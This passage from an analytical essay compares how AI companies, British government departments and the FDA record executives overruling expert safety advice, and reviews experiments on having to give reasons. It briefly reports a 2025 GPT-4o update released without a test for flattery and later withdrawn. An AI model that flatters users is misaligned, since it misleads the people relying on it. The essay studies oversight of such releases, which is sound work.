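Rewriting the rules quickly might not have been better. If OpenAI had published new rules on September 2 and released Astra under them on September 3, critics could have asked whether it had written the rules to fit the model. Publishing them in August, before it knew how well the safeguards would perform, would have avoided both problems.

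On the published evidence, Astra passes the first two questions. It probably passes the half of the third about receiving advice, since the group made a recommendation. OpenAI hasn't published a reply to that recommendation or said whether one was needed. The company's account of the release doesn't mention the board, so the fourth question has no public answer.

| Case | Main source | Review complete and unaltered? | Authorised decision-maker? | Advice received and answered in writing? | Could someone able to reverse it learn in time? |
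|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Testimony and Microsoft's admission | No | Unclear | No advice to answer | Directors reportedly not told |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Testimony | Yes (Murati), no (Musk's lawyer) | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Press, anonymous staff | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes | No adverse advice reported | Unknown |
| o3, 2025 | Press, anonymous staff | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes | No adverse advice reported | Unknown |
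| Bard, 2023 | Press, anonymous staff | Disputed | Yes, according to Gennai | Original advice may not have reached the leaders | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Company account | Yes, but with no test for flattery | Not named | Received, with reasons published afterwards | Yes, and OpenAI withdrew it |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | Court documents | No formal review reported | Yes | Received, with no written reply reported | Unknown |
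| Astra, 2026 | Company account | Yes | Yes, but not named | Received, with no reply published | Unknown |

### Why the cases can't give a rate

This table includes only cases that somebody revealed, and people have much more reason to reveal some cases than others. We therefore can't infer from the number of rows whether AI companies bypass reviews often or rarely.

An overrule that causes no harm is especially hard to find. If a chief executive rejects reviewers' advice to wait six weeks and nothing goes wrong, the reviewers have little to gain by risking their jobs to tell a reporter, and the company can publish an accurate safety report without mentioning their advice. A harmless bypass is even less likely to become public, because the people who would have objected may never learn of it.

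Suppose two companies each release 100 models. One bypasses two reviews and the other bypasses 20, but former employees reveal two bypasses at each. The public record would show the same number for both companies, although the second bypassed ten times as many reviews. Nobody can estimate the real number from the two known cases without knowing how likely each bypass was to become public.

The same problem makes it hard to compare real companies, because a company that kept more secret would look safer. OpenAI accounts for most of the table, either alone or with Microsoft, but it has also faced a trial in which former executives testified under oath, has many former employees who talk to the press, and has published a detailed account of at least one of its own mistakes.

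The cases also cannot show whether overruling reviewers usually turns out badly, because decisions that went well are missing from the record. OpenAI explained how it had weighed its testers' unease about GPT-4o because the update failed. If users had liked the update, the company would have had no reason to publish an explanation, and the testers' concern would probably have remained private.

Companies have the opposite incentive when they act cautiously. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra within a day of forming them, after the Hugging Face incident had damaged its reputation. Its published schedule of pauses shows some of the delay, but outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model. Estimating how often executives overrule their reviewers would require an organisation that records every case when it happens, including those nobody complains about.

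## Recorded overrules in British government and American drug regulation

British government departments and the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both let one person overrule expert advice, and both keep a written record when it happens. In Britain, a minister can order officials to spend money over their formal objections. At the FDA, the director of a review centre can approve a drug that the centre's scientists want to refuse. Neither system records every disagreement, but outsiders can read far more of these files than of any AI company's.

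### How a British official objects

Every department has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. This official answers to Parliament for the department's spending and checks proposals against four tests. Regularity means the department has the legal power and Parliament's authority to spend the money. Propriety means the spending meets the standards Parliament expects of public officials. The other two tests are value for money and feasibility, which is whether the department can carry out the plan.

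If a proposal fails any of these tests, the officer must ask the minister for a written direction, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Once the minister gives one, the officer carries out the decision and the minister is responsible for it.

According to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*, the officer should first try to solve the problem with the minister. Peter Riddell, then the institute's chief executive, told Civil Service World that this stage involves "a long period of vigorous argument". If the minister still wants to proceed, the officer puts the objection in a letter and shouldn't spend the money until the minister replies by letter. Officials can't veto the spending, but it can't go ahead unless the minister signs. Under OpenAI's "filibuster" clause, by contrast, leadership can release a model without hearing from the reviewers.

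The department sends the letters to the Treasury and to the National Audit Office, which audits the government on Parliament's behalf. The auditors normally pass them to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending. Since 2011 the government has also been expected to publish directions unless there is a reason for confidentiality. For example, publishing a letter that describes the rescue of a struggling company as poor value might prompt its creditors to rush to collect their debts, which would defeat the rescue.

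When a direction is confidential, the officer shares it with the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the select committee that oversees the department. According to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, the officer must also explain why it is secret and estimate when the secrecy will end. The public may not know that the direction exists. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers* that it doesn't publish that information.

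### How often ministers insist

In 2015 the Institute for Government counted 55 ministerial directions since 1990, only five of them since the election of May 2010, or about two and a half a year before the election and one a year after it. The government published none between 2011 and 2014. The annual number then rose to about 20 in 2020, during the pandemic. Durrant's *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* called this the highest ever. The government's list has entries for every year since 2018, including 2026.

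The early figures are probably too low. The prime minister told Parliament that departments didn't have to tell the Treasury about directions on value for money until December 1994 (Hansard, 1999). The government also kept no central record of objections that didn't lead to a direction. The count therefore shows how often ministers insisted, but not how often officials objected or ministers gave way.

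### Kids Company

Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable children. In April 2015 the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, gave it £4.265 million on condition that it overhaul its finances. The charity soon asked for £3 million more. On June 26 Richard Heaton, the department's permanent secretary, wrote to ministers, saying the charity hadn't met the April conditions. He had only "limited confidence" that it would carry out its new plans and meet the new grant's stringent conditions, according to Civil Service World's *Kids Company collapse*.

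Three days later, Letwin and Hancock (2015), in *Kids Company*, thanked Heaton for his advice, noted his concerns and directed him to proceed. Civil Service World's *Ministers at odds with top Cabinet Office official Richard Heaton* reported that the ministers pointed to the "clear conditions" on the money. The direction would take effect only once the charity agreed to them in detail. But Heaton had already considered the conditions and doubted that the charity would meet them, so citing them didn't answer his objection.

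The government published the letters on July 16, while Kids Company was still open. The charity received the £3 million and closed, insolvent, on August 5. Shortly before the closure, Freeguard's *Firm direction* quoted a colleague at the Institute for Government who thought the news provided "rapid vindication" of Heaton's request.

That verdict may have been too quick. In 2021 a High Court judge refused to disqualify the charity's former trustees from running companies. She found that its restructuring would probably have succeeded without the unfounded allegations of abuse that became public just before the charity closed. Neither Heaton nor the ministers could have foreseen those allegations, so the collapse is weak evidence that he was right to object. His objection still looks reasonable given what he knew in June, because the charity had just broken its promises about the previous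 grant.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* found that the charity had received at least £46 million of public money over the years, so the direction covered less than 7% of the total. Tim Loughton, a former education minister, said that civil servants had raised concerns "all the time", according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants raised Kids Company concerns “all the time”*. He also said that the charity later received grants against the advice behind its earlier funding. *Kids Company* (Foster, 2015) reported that Heaton had considered asking for a direction on an earlier grant. The system recorded the final disagreement well, but much of the earlier concern led to no direction.

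### The approval of eteplirsen

The FDA's most fully documented overrule concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this genetic disease make little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and usually lose the ability to walk by about age 13. The company Sarepta applied in 2015 to sell the drug, which was meant to help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

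The dispute was about accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a substitute measurement, such as the level of a protein, is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

Both sides agreed that eteplirsen raised dystrophin very slightly. In the more reliable of Sarepta's studies, 48 weeks of treatment raised it by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that would usually have made the decision, saw no good reason to expect such a small increase to help anyone. In another study, twelve boys had taken the drug for about three and a half years, and their condition had worsened much as it does in untreated patients. Unger thought Sarepta should test far higher doses. His review team unanimously recommended refusal, and in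 April 2016 a committee of outside advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval.

Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre and ranked above Unger, decided to approve the drug. In a July 14 memo, she argued that even low levels of dystrophin were likely to matter to patients. She had told the outside advisers that the FDA works hard to avoid approving useless drugs but often gives little thought to the harm to patients when it rejects useful ones. She accepted that the studies had serious flaws, and thought that was why the law required confirmatory trials.

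Unger appealed four days later, and Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the board that interviewed both sides. Her memo to the FDA's commissioner, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), reports that Woodcock told the board Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and couldn't afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs without approval. Sarepta's need for money has no bearing on whether a tiny increase in protein helps patients, though it may be a good reason to want the drug approved.

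The board could judge only the process. It found that Unger had enough opportunity to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, so it didn't recommend sending the decision back to her. But it was troubled by how early she had become involved. She had told the reviewers on May 4, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews, that she intended to approve the drug. When she circulated her own draft in July, only three people commented, and only one challenged her reasoning in any detail. Unger and another member of the team told the board they had seen no point in arguing.

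An executive can therefore weaken a review without skipping a test or changing the findings. The eteplirsen approval passes all four questions set out earlier for an AI release. The reviewers finished their work, Woodcock had the authority to decide, she gave written reasons, and the commissioner heard about the dispute before the approval. None of the questions would reveal that reviewers had stopped arguing because they already knew what the decision would be.

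### The commissioner's ruling and the published file

Nobody except Woodcock had formally judged Unger's scientific objection. The drug centre could have convened a panel, but it would have reported to Woodcock, so both sides agreed to skip it. Borio's board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or ask independent experts to do so. Borio also said that, in her own view, the evidence didn't justify approval.

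Califf ruled on September 16 that he would defer to Woodcock's "judgment and authority", Lincoln Daily News reported. He found no sign that patients' groups or other outside pressure had unduly influenced her, but warned that the shortcomings in the drug's development shouldn't set a broad precedent. He later said he didn't think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). This is a sensible safeguard against political interference, but it meant that the only person who could have reversed the decision chose not to judge whether it was right.

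The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19 and published the internal documents, including Unger's appeal and Borio's criticisms. Publication didn't prevent a similar dispute over golodirsen, another Sarepta drug for the same disease that relied on the same substitute measurement. Unger objected to it, but Peter Stein, a more senior official, granted the company's appeal, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. Stein also criticised Sarepta for failing to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. That trial was still unfinished in June 2024, nearly eight years after the approval that required it.

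### Two approvals of Elevidys

In June 2023 Peter Marks, who directed the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, granted accelerated approval to Elevidys for boys aged four and five who could still walk. Elevidys is a Sarepta gene therapy that gives muscle cells instructions for making a shortened form of the protein dystrophin. Marks's reviewers had advised against approval, although outside advisers had narrowly voted in favour.

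The confirmatory trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, the treated boys scored 0.65 points higher on the main measure, a test of movement, and a difference that small could easily have arisen by chance. They did better on some secondary measures. For example, they got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster.

In *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, Singer and Wang (2024) recommended refusing to extend the approval. Sarepta hadn't specified in advance how it would adjust its tests of the secondary measures for the number of comparisons. If researchers compare enough measures, some will look good by chance. Singer and Wang accepted that the drug might help some patients, but the trial couldn't show which ones.

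Marks overruled them in June 2024. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he admitted that the trial had failed on its main measure but found the other results "compelling". Several measures had improved together, and the FDA had accepted two of them as the main measure for other Duchenne drugs. These are real arguments, but the memo doesn't mention the missing plan, which was the reviewers' main reason for distrusting those results. Marks gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. The company had data on only eight patients in the second group.

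The FDA published the memo, so anyone can check it, and one of its figures is almost certainly wrong. Marks compared the boys' gain in how fast they could get up with the smallest gain patients would notice, which an outside study estimated at 0.023 rises per second. He gave the boys' gain as 0.4, about 17 times as much. But the margin of error printed beside that figure runs from 0.02 to 0.07, so the real number was probably about 0.04. That would still exceed the threshold, but not by enough to justify Marks's description of the gain as "well above" it.

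*Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen in February 2025, drew on the reviewers' published document. In the following months, two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug to such patients in June and briefly halted all American shipments in July at the FDA's request. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who cannot walk, kept it for those aged four and over who can, and added its strongest type of warning about liver damage. Marks had left the agency that spring after a dispute about vaccines.

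The deaths make the 2024 decision look worse, but they don't show that the reviewers were right to argue that the drug might not work. Marks and the reviewers largely agreed about its safety. If he had followed their advice, fewer patients who couldn't walk would have received the drug, which would have prevented harm, though not for the reason the reviewers gave.

### How often the FDA goes against a vote

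The FDA's outside advisers vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with the agency's decisions. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the vote. The FDA approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a favourable vote (97%) and 20 of the 60 that received an unfavourable one (33%). When the FDA departed from the advice on a new drug, it was usually more lenient than its advisers.

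An earlier study seems to show the opposite. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

Part of the difference may come from when the researchers recorded the FDA's decision. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, the FDA was stricter than its committees in 62 cases. Of these, 48 concerned new products, 29 of which the FDA later approved. These 29 count as disagreements if researchers look only at the FDA's first response, but may count as agreements if they look a few years later. Counting them as agreements would reduce the disagreement rate from 22% to about 14%. The two studies also cover different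 years and products.

Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes a more recent study that found only six approvals in six years after an unfavourable vote, and more agreement overall since 2015. But the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee also fell, from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). An agency can raise its rate of agreement by not consulting people who might disagree. The choice of advisers matters too. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said that the FDA had recently convened ad hoc committees whose members had apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest".

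These counts also miss some of the most important overrules. If one adviser had changed sides on eteplirsen, Woodcock's decision would have counted as agreement with the committee, even though her own staff would still have opposed it. Marks overruled his staff on both approvals of Elevidys, but neither would appear as a disagreement in such a study, because the first matched the advisers' vote and the advisers did not vote on the second.

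### Why disagreement rates don't show who was right

A high rate of agreement may mean that the advice was good, that the decision-maker followed it without much thought, or that the advisers and the decision-maker relied on the same misleading trial. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because an agency that sends its advisers only the hardest cases should expect more disagreement than one that sends them everything.

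Outcomes would help, but we usually see them for only one of the two choices. When the FDA approves a drug against advice, doctors can learn whether it harms people, and later trials may show whether it works. When the agency follows the advice and refuses the drug, few patients take it, and the company may stop studying it. Even if all 20 approvals after unfavourable votes turned out well, that would not show that the 40 refusals were mistakes. An AI company would face the same problem if it compared the models it released against advice with those it held back.

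A yes-or-no vote also does not show how sure the advisers were. The FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021 although 10 of the 11 advisers had voted against approval, and several resigned in protest. A simple count gives that decision the same weight as one made after a 7–6 vote. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines how often cancer advisers said they had struggled to choose between yes and no.

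### What openness achieved

The British figures are consistent with openness deterring weak overrules. Directions became rarer around the time the government began publishing them by default, and Durrant writes that ministers who receive a warning normally choose another option. But a new government also took office in 2010, and it may have proposed fewer things that officials disliked. Publication could also have deterred officials from objecting, since a permanent secretary who asks for a direction embarrasses a minister they have to keep working with. The files also can't show whether writing down reasons improves a decision, which would have to be tested with experiments.

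There is better evidence that openness helped people examine decisions afterwards. The National Audit Office announced its investigation of Kids Company two months after the letters appeared, and MPs then questioned Heaton about what he had known. Critics of eteplirsen and Elevidys could quote the FDA's own scientists. But this scrutiny rarely undid a decision. It came too late to recover most of the money Kids Company had spent, and the FDA restricted Elevidys because patients died, not because someone found a weakness in Marks's memo.

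Directions also shift blame, partly by design. At the hearing on Kids Company, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee said that accounting officers should require a direction, if necessary, "to locate responsibility on Ministers". Riddell described the letter as protection for the official. That protection could tempt an official to ask for a direction and stop trying to prevent a bad decision. In practice it was limited, because the chair told Heaton and a colleague that the hearing was about whether they had done their jobs. The letters put responsibility on the people who made the decision, so it would be unfair to call this merely a transfer of blame. The Institute for Government's *One direction* notes that ministers give most directions for entirely legitimate reasons.

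### How an AI company differs

An AI company could copy the letters and memos fairly easily, but much of their effect comes from outside the department or agency. Ministers and accounting officers have public duties and answer to Parliament. The law sets the standard that a drug must meet, so Woodcock and Marks had to explain how the evidence met a standard they hadn't written. A chief executive who overrules a safety review may be applying a standard that the company wrote and can change.

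The National Audit Office can investigate a grant without a minister's permission, whereas most outsiders who examine an AI company's models do so on terms the company has agreed to, at least until Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028.

The FDA also publishes its reviewers' work after it approves a new drug, with trade secrets removed. Unger could expect outsiders to read his objection in his own words, which gave Woodcock a reason to answer it carefully. Safety reviewers at an AI company usually can't expect this, because the company owns the file and decides how much to release. They may also have less protection than FDA reviewers if they complain.

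The decision-makers' interests also differ. Woodcock and Marks were judging another organisation's product and did not stand to earn money from its sales, while a chief executive may profit from a release. Even without that conflict, Woodcock made up her mind before her reviewers had finished, and Marks left his reviewers' main objection unanswered. The public knows this only because the FDA released the files.

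## Experiments on having to give reasons

To test whether having to give reasons improves decisions, psychologists have compared the judgements of people who were asked to justify them with those of people who were not. They use the term *accountability* for the expectation of having to explain oneself to someone.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability sometimes reduced errors of judgement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made them worse. People thought most carefully when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know. It also helped if that person was well informed, wanted an accurate answer, cared how they had reached their opinion and had a legitimate reason to ask. Few requirements to give reasons meet all these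 conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

The conditions matter because people who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it, and people who have already taken a position can look for arguments in its favour. Without these easier options, people have to work out what a critic might say.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to information of little value, or were more open to plausible but false reasoning. People trying hard to be thorough may give weight to irrelevant facts.

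### Before and after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants anonymity and told the rest that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They described that participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others stated a position first.

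Two coders then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1. One who thought that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. Higher scores required an attempt to relate such considerations to each other.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Score when they wrote before taking a position | Score when they wrote afterwards |
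|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position first made no real difference to how people thought if they didn't have to justify it. People who did have to justify it thought more simply, because they mostly listed reasons why they were right. They had known from the start that they would have to explain themselves, so the warning alone didn't prevent this. A chief executive who promises customers a launch date and writes the memo later is in much the same position. Woodcock was too, because she signed her reasons for approving eteplirsen ten weeks after announcing that she intended to approve it.

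Participants in the experiment also adjusted their opinions to suit the audience. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores were more liberal, anonymous participants who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions averaged 4.80. Those expecting to talk to a liberal averaged about 5.5, and those expecting a conservative about 4.4. A chief executive writing a memo to the board may make the same adjustment, since he or she usually has a good idea of what the directors want to hear.

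The four issues had no agreed right answers, so nobody could check whether the more complex thinkers reached better conclusions. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 out of 7 for complexity.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) distinguish accountability for how a decision is made from accountability for how it turns out, and note that most organisations mix the two. A chief executive who has to show the board how they weighed the safety group's objection faces process accountability, while one who loses a bonus if the model causes harm faces outcome accountability.

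Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. Participants who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly and gave probabilities that better matched how often events happened. In a well-known 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that these participants were also less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment. That result now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2021. They first kept as close as possible to the original materials, and when that didn't reproduce the result, they ran a second experiment with stronger accountability.

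*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment in which Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau had people make simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Participants who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer of the risky choices that would probably benefit themselves at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain the likely outcome, apparently because they felt less free to do as they liked. The finding bears directly on executives who profit from a release, but a chief executive who can replace the reviewers, and perhaps influence who joins the board, may not feel any less free after writing a memo.

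A much larger and longer experiment favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 forecasters for ten months. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored only on accuracy, only on their methods and explanations, or equally on both. All three groups received the same training.

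The researchers compared the groups using the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.125. The averaged forecasts of the group that answered for its methods scored 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.28 for the group that answered for accuracy. The gap widened over the months.

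Some accountability still seemed better than none. In a separate comparison, forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28 and those who were not held accountable scored 0.41 (lower is better), though Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were not well matched.

Patil and colleagues had already suggested why laboratory results might not hold elsewhere. Participants in most of the laboratory studies didn't know what the evaluators considered a good method, so the safest course was to think broadly. People in organisations usually know the approved method and can follow it without thinking much. The forecasters also had guidelines, although fairly loose ones.

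Outcome accountability would be much harder to use for AI releases. The forecasters learned how a question had turned out about three times a month, whereas a dangerous model might cause no harm for years, or at all, so a lucky executive would be hard to distinguish from one who had judged the risk correctly. People also manipulate the outcomes they answer for. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services. If an AI company gave executives bonuses for a year without safety incidents, its staff might report fewer of the incidents that occurred.

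The forecasting experiment did find one clear benefit of holding people accountable for their process. Their explanations improved readers' own forecasts more than the other groups' explanations did. A chief executive's memo might therefore help the directors form their own judgement, even if writing it does little for the chief executive's.

### Clinicians who had to justify antibiotics

A trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016 comes closer to an overrule, because clinicians were asked to explain themselves only when they went against medical guidelines, whereas the forecasters weren't rejecting anyone's advice. The 248 clinicians, at 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, often prescribed antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics don't cure.

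For 18 months, each practice received one or more of three interventions, or none:

- **Accountable justification.** When a clinician ordered an antibiotic that the guidelines didn't support, the software asked for a written reason and warned that it would appear in the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would state "no justification given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.
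- **Suggested alternatives.** The software listed other treatments.
- **Peer comparison.** Clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

Every practice, including the controls, also received education about the guidelines. Since a practice could have several interventions at once, Meeker and colleagues used a statistical model to separate their effects. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses in which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic.

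| Intervention | Start of trial | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 percentage points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |

Requiring clinicians to write a reason therefore reduced prescribing by a useful amount. But prescribing also fell by 11 points among clinicians who didn't have to justify anything, perhaps because of the education or because they knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. The fall in the justification group was 18 points, so looking at that group alone would make the effect of written reasons seem more than twice as large as it was.

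*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports an earlier pilot in which the rate of inappropriate prescribing across all clinicians fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. None of the three interventions made a significant difference to that rate, but so few inappropriate prescriptions remained that any effect would have been hard to detect.

It's also unclear why the requirement worked. The clinicians may have thought harder, worried about who would read the record, or found it quicker to cancel the order than to write a sentence. If inconvenience explains most of the effect, little of it would carry over to AI releases, because a chief executive won't drop a release worth billions of dollars to avoid writing two pages.

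The trial also counted every fall in these prescriptions as an improvement, which is reasonable when the guidelines are sound. But a safety group's objections can include many false alarms, so a rule that only made overruling more trouble would stop some sensible releases as well as reckless ones.

### After the trial ended

The effect of the written reasons faded once the software no longer required them. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the following 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while it continued to fall among the controls, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap between the groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. These figures come from a statistical model whose starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final ones.

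The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with that group's rate rising only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly below the controls'. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the monthly emails may have led them to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. All the clinicians had volunteered, and the follow-up covered only a year.

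Requiring written reasons did work while the clinicians had to give them, and a company can keep such a rule in force indefinitely. But the trial gives no reason to expect an executive who has written several good memos to keep reasoning the same way after the company drops the requirement.

### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible dangers, such as two drugs that interact badly. Doctors can usually dismiss a warning, and some systems ask them why. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. Expert assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of those dismissals appropriate.

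The range is so wide partly because the alerts vary in quality. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so this figure isn't typical, but it shows that frequent dismissal can be a sensible response to bad advice.

Doctors also dismiss good warnings. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Doctors dismissed 78.2% of the alerts, and assessors judged only 85 of the 289 dismissals they checked to be appropriate. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 alerts dismissed 90.5% of them, while the others dismissed about 70%. Those 40 may have stopped reading the alerts because they saw so many, or they may have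 treated different patients.

Requiring a reason doesn't solve this if any reason is accepted. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 occasions on which primary-care clinicians dismissed an alert about drug interactions, 158 of them inappropriately. The clinicians had to choose a reason from a list, and in 44% of cases they chose "will monitor as recommended". Three stock reasons together accounted for about three-quarters of cases. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times, and six of those times they wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug.

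The study looked at only one period, so it can't show that reasons decayed into stock phrases, though people often describe the result that way. The clinicians may have clicked the most convenient option from the first day. Some may also have meant it, since a doctor who promises to monitor a patient may well do so, but careful and careless doctors leave the same record.

The antibiotic software left less room for this because clinicians had to write their own words where colleagues would see them. No trial appears to have compared the two designs directly, so the difference in format is a plausible but unproven explanation for the better results. Executives at an AI company would also probably overrule safety reviews too rarely to start dismissing the request for reasons out of habit, but they could still copy the last memo, particularly if the board had accepted it without questions.

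### From prescriptions to AI releases

Some experiments have tested professionals rather than students and ordinary volunteers, with mixed results. In research described by Accountable Governance, a project at Utrecht University, professional regulators received incomplete and conflicting information. Those who felt accountable remembered it more accurately and didn't give undue weight to whatever they had read last. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what their own colleagues or clients would accept rather than what was most accurate. An executive who has to please investors, staff and directors seems more like the advertising staff than the regulators.

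*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found many benefits but cautioned that results from behavioural research don't always carry over to public administration. Applying them to AI companies is a larger step, because a chief executive might overrule a safety group once a year, on a question that experts can't settle, with thousands of lives at stake. A clinician, by comparison, treats several patients with coughs in a week, the right answer is usually known, and a mistake affects few people.

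Researchers could not easily repeat the antibiotic trial with AI releases. Suppose executives overrule good advice in 20% of contested releases, and requiring written reasons would cut that to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 contested releases with the requirement and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the industry had ten such releases a year, the trial would take 40 years. Researchers would also have to decide which advice had been good.

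Power may matter even more than numbers. The participants in these experiments answered to people who could embarrass them or lower their scores, and whom they couldn't dismiss. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) proposes that expecting to explain a decision has less effect when people see the audience as symbolic, and may make them defensive when they see it as punitive. This is a hypothesis about teachers, but it fits the older findings. A chief executive who expects the board to approve anything has little reason to anticipate its objections.

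Companies could test part of this on a smaller scale by giving managers realistic but invented safety reviews and randomly assigning them to write down their reasons before deciding, afterwards or not at all. Independent experts could plant a serious flaw in some of the release plans and count how many managers noticed it. This exercise would measure accuracy, which the 1989 experiment couldn't, but it wouldn't reproduce the financial and deadline pressures of a real release.

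## What a record of an overrule should contain

Writing a memo may do little for a chief executive's own judgement, but other people need it to check the decision. The file needs more than one document so that someone reading it a year later can answer all four questions, which cover the review, the authority to decide, the written reply and notice to the board.

| What the file should contain | What it helps to prove | What it can't prove |
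|---|---|---|
| The tests and reports that the rules required, beside those that staff completed | The review was complete | The tests were good ones |
| The safety group's advice in its own words, with any dissents | What the reviewers advised | Nobody pressed them beforehand |
| The rule that gives this person the decision, and any delegation | The decision-maker had the authority | The rule is sensible |
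| The time at which the decision-maker opened the advice | The advice arrived before the decision | The decision-maker understood it |
| A written answer to each objection | The decision-maker understood the objections | The answers are right |
| The residual risk, and the name of the person accepting it | Who accepted what | The estimate is accurate |
| Conditions, monitoring and an expiry date | What would change the decision | Anyone will check |
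| Notice to the board, with the times of notice and release | Directors could have acted | They read it |

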